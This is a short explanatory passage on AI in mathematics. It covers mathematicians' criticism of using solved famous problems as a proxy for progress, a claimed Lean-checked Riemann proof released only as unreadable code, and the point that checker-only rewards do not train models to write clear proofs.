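Many mathematicians object to using famous problems to measure progress. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they criticize companies for treating solutions as the goal, when solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it.

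The Riemann proof, released two months later, illustrates the concern. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Until then, mathematicians can rely on the theorem but cannot learn from the argument or adapt its methods to other problems.

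A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not it is clear, so rewards based only on the checker's result don't train a model to write clearly. Developers could reward clear exposition too, but they would again have to judge quality without a simple test. When people can follow an AI proof, they can build on it, as Sawin did with the unit distance construction.
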